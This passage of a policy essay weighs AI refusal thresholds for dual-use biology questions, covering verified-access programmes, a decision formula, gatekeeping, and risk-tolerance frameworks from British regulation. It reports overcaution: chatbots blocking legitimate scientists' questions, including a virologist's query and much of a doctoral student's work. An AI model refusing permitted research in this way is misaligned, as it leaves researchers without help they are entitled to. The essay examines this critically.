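| H5N1 papers | Whether the papers would enable misuse soon | Open science against caution about a pandemic | The journals, with government advice, and the Dutch government |
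| Toxic molecules | How much the details would help an attacker | Checking a result against keeping it from attackers | The authors and a journal |
| Claude requests | What the users intended | Medical progress against the risk of a weapon | Anthropic |

Better evidence could have settled some of these disputes. With it, the H5N1 board reached a unanimous vote on Kawaoka's paper, though not on Fouchier's. If Anthropic could have proved that the chikungunya researchers were making a vaccine, most people who wanted a refusal would probably have had less reason to insist on one. But neither a better estimate of the virus's danger nor a closer reading of the application could establish the purpose of the work.

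The chemical-plant dispute is the clearest conflict of values. Even a perfect forecast of accidents and attacks would not have shown how much weight to give each kind of death, or how much safety to give up for a community's right to know. Congress had the strongest claim to decide both questions, and it asked for evidence on both sides before the agencies wrote the final rule. That process took a year, and a chatbot has to respond in seconds, so a legislature could set the weights in advance but could not judge each request.

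Who has the authority to decide is a separate problem. Inglesby and Casar objected to relying on a private firm's voluntary efforts, not to its choice of which requests to block. Expertise does not solve this problem either. The H5N1 board could only advise, and the Dutch government, which had legal power, used an export rule that may not have covered the paper.

In all four cases, someone looked for an option between full release and refusal. The US government limited how much plant data each visitor could read, and the 2022 paper left out dangerous details. The H5N1 board wanted to send the details only to people with a legitimate need for them, and still called for a way to do so after reversing its recommendation. Anthropic asked for much the same thing 14 years later.

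## Verified access and shared decision procedures

AI companies now offer something like the selective access that the H5N1 board wanted in 2012. A company that can tell a vaccine researcher from an anonymous user can set a different refusal threshold for each.

It can also split up the judgments behind a threshold, so that the public or a legislature could decide how much risk to tolerate and specialists could work out which answers would exceed that level. Regulators of other hazards have divided decisions this way for decades, but the idea has made little progress in AI.

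### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic offers the model behind Fable 5.2 under a second name, Mythos 5.2, with looser safeguards for users it has vetted. Biologists apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic described in September 2026 when it released the previous version. Participants use the model under safeguards designed for professional research, and all other safeguards stay in place.

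Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government and said it was coordinating with the government to admit more American and foreign partners. By November, life scientists could apply for the newest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Neither announcement gives the number of participants, lists the checks, or explains whether the government can veto an applicant. Officials have had that kind of power before, as ERP Today's *life sciences AI* reports that the earlier Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved US organisations even after the June export controls ended.

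Protein design gives some idea of what verified users gain. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to 12 targets, an early step in making many drugs, and two outside organisations tested the designs. Nearly half the designs worked, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic considers typical. Much of the benefit may come from looser safeguards rather than the stronger model. In a later protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85%, and the less capable Opus 5.5 scored 83% with its safeguards off. On a benchmark of general scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the restrictions seem to have little effect on performance outside biology.

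### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI has several programmes, which differ in whom they admit and which models they open.

| Programme | Who can apply | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a legitimate biology purpose | OpenAI's mainline models for biological work |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements; US university labs through a separate plan | OpenAI's most capable life-science model |
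| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Select institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers in dual-use areas |

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply for the organisation, and their research must fit its mission. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. The terms also cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders such as regular access reviews, and a named person who watches for insider threats. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse.

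OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", but it still blocks answers associated with weaponisation, even for vetted users.

Access to GPT-Rosalind is narrower. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* warns that buying a subscription does not grant access, and OpenAI's *Request access* says the release is limited and may not have room for every applicant. OpenAI sponsors access for trusted developers of defensive tools, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. These tools include early-warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments*.

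### What verification does to the decision rule

Verification changes p, the chance that the person asking is malicious. Let a be the share of malicious users who pass the checks, and b the share of legitimate users who pass. The odds that a verified user is malicious are then

p/(1−p) × a/b

In the earlier invented example, one malicious person sends the question for every 99 legitimate users who send it. If 1% of the malicious users and 95% of the legitimate ones get verified, the chance that a verified user is malicious is about 1 in 9,400. Among unverified users, the chance rises to 1 in 6, because most of the legitimate users have been verified.

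| Invented case | Cutoff | No verification (1 in 100) | Verified (1 in 9,400) | Unverified (1 in 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimates | 1 in 1,000 | Refuse | Answer | Refuse |
| Experts cut u a hundredfold | 1 in 11 | Answer | Answer | Refuse |
| Public weights harm ten times more | 1 in 10,000 | Refuse | Refuse, narrowly | Refuse |

On the starting estimates, verification lets the company answer 95% of the legitimate users it would otherwise have refused. If u is a hundred times smaller, the company would have answered everyone without verification, but verification gives it a reason to refuse unverified users, including legitimate scientists who could not pass the checks.

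A professional probably also gains more from an answer than a casual user does, which raises B, but a malicious professional with a laboratory could do more with it, which raises u. If both rise tenfold, the cutoff doesn't change. The announcements give no figures for a or b, so outsiders cannot tell how much the companies' checks reduce p.

### Scientists without an institution

OpenAI requires an organisation to apply, which shuts out people who pay for their own accounts. Several of them complain in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. A virologist in Taiwan, whose university has no institutional account, reports that the safeguards blocked a question about acidity inside infected cells. An American doctoral student in immunology writes that restrictions affect half of their work. The researcher who started the thread worries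 that the policy will further disadvantage scientists in Brazil and other countries where equipment and computing are already hard to get.

These are anonymous posts by people with a grievance, so they don't show how common the problem is. But OpenAI's terms do bar individuals from applying on their own behalf, and its academic plan for GPT-Rosalind covers only American universities. Cheaper subscriptions do not solve this. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offers 10,000 free or discounted places to scientists around the world, but Fable still sends their life sciences research questions to weaker models.

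The doctoral student suggests verifying individuals once a year, using identity documents, a background check, grant numbers or transcripts, and publications. This would raise b in the decision rule, and the company would treat fewer legitimate scientists as suspicious for lack of paperwork. The student admits that background checks are easier for US citizens. Anthropic may be more open to the idea, since its description of Mythos 5.1 mentions vetted individuals as well as organisations.

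A defender of OpenAI's rule could reply that an institution can supervise the work and notice and report odd behaviour, as well as confirm who someone is. An independent scientist may have nobody to do that. This reasonably justifies giving individuals less access than institutions, but it is a weak argument for refusing the virologist's question. The virologist also writes that the policy is pushing them towards other AI services, which may have weaker safeguards and no monitoring.

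### Gatekeepers

OpenAI reserves the right to suspend access "in its sole discretion", and its published terms include no appeal. By contrast, American select-agent regulations let scientists and laboratories appeal if the government denies them access to dangerous pathogens. A company could allow similar appeals without loosening its criteria. It could publish its reasons for rejection and let an outside panel review disputed cases.

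Involving a government makes the gatekeeper more accountable, at least to that country's voters. Officials may also have intelligence that a company lacks about suspicious institutions. But a virologist in Taiwan cannot vote in American elections, and the June 2026 order showed how quickly the US government can cut off foreigners. If access to the best models becomes important for vaccine research, other countries will depend on American officials for that access. Anthropic's plan to admit international partners would help those partners, but their access would still depend on American officials.

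### Privacy and insiders

Verification also means closer monitoring. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to check for misuse, which could worry a company whose questions reveal an unpatented drug. Anthropic is introducing a system that stores the data and runs automated checks on the customer's own cloud infrastructure. Until that system is available, eligible cybersecurity customers can keep an existing exemption from data retention, but Anthropic mentions no such exemption for biologists.

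Under the new system, the customer does any human review by default. This protects trade secrets and works well against a rogue employee, but it works badly if the institution itself is the danger, as Biopreparat was.

Vetted people have probably misused their access to pathogens before. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them. He died before any trial, and a 2011 National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed almost any check of identity, institution and purpose.

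Verified professionals who might misuse their access are a reason to keep some limits on everyone, but not a good reason to abandon verification. Without it, a company must either give strangers the same answers as professionals or refuse both. A verified user also has a name and an employer on record, so investigators could trace misuse more easily. That might deter some people, although it would do little to deter someone who expected to escape suspicion.

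### Analysis and deliberation

Verification does not determine how cautious to be. In the invented example, a verified user gets an answer under the starting estimates but not under the public's weighting, so someone still has to choose which to use.

In *Understanding Risk* (1996), a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended making such choices by alternating between analysis and deliberation. In analysis, experts answer factual questions by the methods of their field. In deliberation, officials, experts and the people affected discuss what to study and what the results mean. Agencies had often asked scientists to complete a risk assessment and then explain it to everyone else, which the committee thought failed when the scientists had studied the wrong question.

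Under this analytic-deliberative process, affected people help frame the problem and choose which harms and options the experts examine. The experts collect and test the evidence. Everyone then discusses the uncertainties, after which the experts may need to do more work. The responsible agency still makes the decision, so the public can influence it but not veto it. This partly answers Rudner and Douglas, because citizens who join at the start can say which mistakes they most want the experts to avoid.

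After the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, oil companies and a citizens' council used rival technical studies to argue over tanker safety in Alaska's Prince William Sound. In the mid-1990s they joined the Coast Guard and the state's environmental regulator in overseeing a single study. George Busenberg found in *Collaborative and Adversarial Analysis in Environmental Policy* (1999) that the joint study helped the parties agree on improvements, including a more capable rescue tug. But a National Research Council review in 1998 criticised the study's methods, which shows that parties can agree on an analysis with serious flaws.

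The council returned to the subject in *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008) and concluded that participation usually improves decisions and their legitimacy when agencies run it well, but that a badly run process can do more harm than good.

### Bands of tolerable risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates hazards at work, expressed tolerable risk in numbers. Frank Layfield, the inspector who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1987 that HSE publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable so that people could debate them. HSE did this for nuclear power in 1988 and extended the framework to other hazards in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

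| Band | Yearly risk of death to an individual | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between the limits | Keep reducing the risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Keep the risk low, usually with no further measures |

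HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable" risks. People tolerate a risk when they are willing to live with it for some benefit, provided that someone controls it and keeps looking for ways to reduce it.

The limits on individual risk ignore how many people die at once, so HSE added a criterion for "societal concern", its term for hazards that would shake trust in the institutions meant to protect people if they occurred. It proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Regulators have rarely put a number on something close to dread, but HSE did so when it doubled the value of preventing a death from cancer, because it thought people would pay more to avoid that kind of death.

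The two kinds of limit can lead to opposite conclusions about AI. The individual risk in Righetti's scenario is only just above the broadly acceptable level, but he estimated that AI would add about 0.85 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills millions. That is more than 40 times HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50. The comparison is rough, since HSE had a single industrial site in mind and Righetti assumed no safeguards. Still, the choice between individual and societal risk could matter more than any plausible correction to his inputs.

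In the British system, Parliament set the general duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE chose the numerical limits and consulted the public on a draft. Companies estimate their own risks, and inspectors check the estimates. The public has a smaller role than under the American committee's proposal, because people mostly comment on limits that officials have drafted.

Decisions did not always follow the numbers, either. In the mid-1990s the British government accepted that fitting automatic train protection to the whole railway would cost too much for the lives it would save. Crashes at Southall in 1997 and Ladbroke Grove in 1999 then killed 38 people. In 2001 a joint public inquiry under John Uff and Lord Cullen recommended advanced train protection even though it would cost far more per death prevented than regulators normally considered reasonable. A technocrat would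 call this a failure of the framework. Someone who gives weight to public judgment could answer that the framework made the price visible and the country then debated it openly.

### Dividing the decision about refusals

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define numerical risk limits for now but argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to set them. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want and require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, which would compete to find the best methods. Private regulators competing for customers might be lenient with them, so the scheme depends on a government willing to withdraw licences.

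Companies have accepted a weaker form of shared decision-making. Around the time of the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to define the level at which severe risks would become intolerable, with input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate. The companies still choose the level. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies also propose the level, but officials can object.

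These proposals concern AI systems as a whole, so setting a refusal threshold also requires translating the tolerable risk into rules for particular requests. Linder and colleagues' method of grading hacking requests is a template for doing this. SecureBio's tiers partly do this for biology by identifying questions that a model should answer only for verified scientists.

Suppose a legislature decided that harm from an attack should count ten times as much as benefits lost through refusals. British nuclear inspectors have used a factor of this size for high risks to the public when judging whether a cost is grossly disproportionate. With the experts' starting estimates, the cutoff would be 1 in 10,000. The verified group in the example, at 1 in 9,400, would narrowly fail, and the company would have to tighten its checks before answering. If later trials cut the estimated uplift a hundredfold,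 the experts could raise the cutoff to about 1 in 100 without another vote by the legislature.

An outside body would then test the system for both dangerous answers and refusals of legitimate requests. The tests would need to include legitimate requests from working scientists, because the company could otherwise pass by refusing nearly everything.

The hardest part for legislators is deciding how much weight to give lost benefits. The British factor was meant for precautions that cost an operator money, but refusals can also delay treatments. If a legislature multiplied only the deaths from attacks by ten, it would treat a death from delayed treatment as a tenth as important. A public vote would at least force supporters and opponents of that weighting to argue about it.

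### Speed, secrecy and borders

Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, while Britain took 14 years to get from Layfield's recommendation to a general framework. No legislature could review every model, but it would not need to, because the relative importance of an epidemic and a delayed vaccine does not change with each release. *Understanding Risk* similarly suggests that, for routine decisions, an agency can deliberate about the procedure and then apply it repeatedly. The estimates of uplift are more likely to cause delay, because trials are slow, and the legislature's weights are of little use if the experts' estimates are for last year's models.

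Secrecy is a more serious problem for deliberation. Citizens cannot examine a list of the most dangerous questions, because publishing it would help attackers. They could still, without laboratory details, weigh a delayed vaccine against a lower chance of an epidemic. A small panel with security clearance could then check how the experts had applied the citizens' answer. The H5N1 board worked partly in this way when it received a classified briefing. But a panel that cannot explain its reasons needs the same trust that people are reluctant to give AI companies. Publishing error rates for broad categories of request would help, as long as the categories did not reveal where the safeguards were weak.

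National borders may be the hardest problem. HSE sets limits for hazards in Britain that mostly affect people who live there, but an epidemic would spread beyond the country whose legislature had accepted the risk. The United States has about 4% of the world's population. If its legislators counted only American deaths in a worldwide epidemic but the full benefit to an American user, u·H in the starting example would fall from 10,000 to about 400, and the cutoff would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 41. Even a fully democratic American decision could therefore be far too lenient for people in other countries.

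Separate national limits would also do little to protect a cautious country, since an attacker could get help in another country. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work towards shared risk thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris summit's final statement did not include any shared thresholds.
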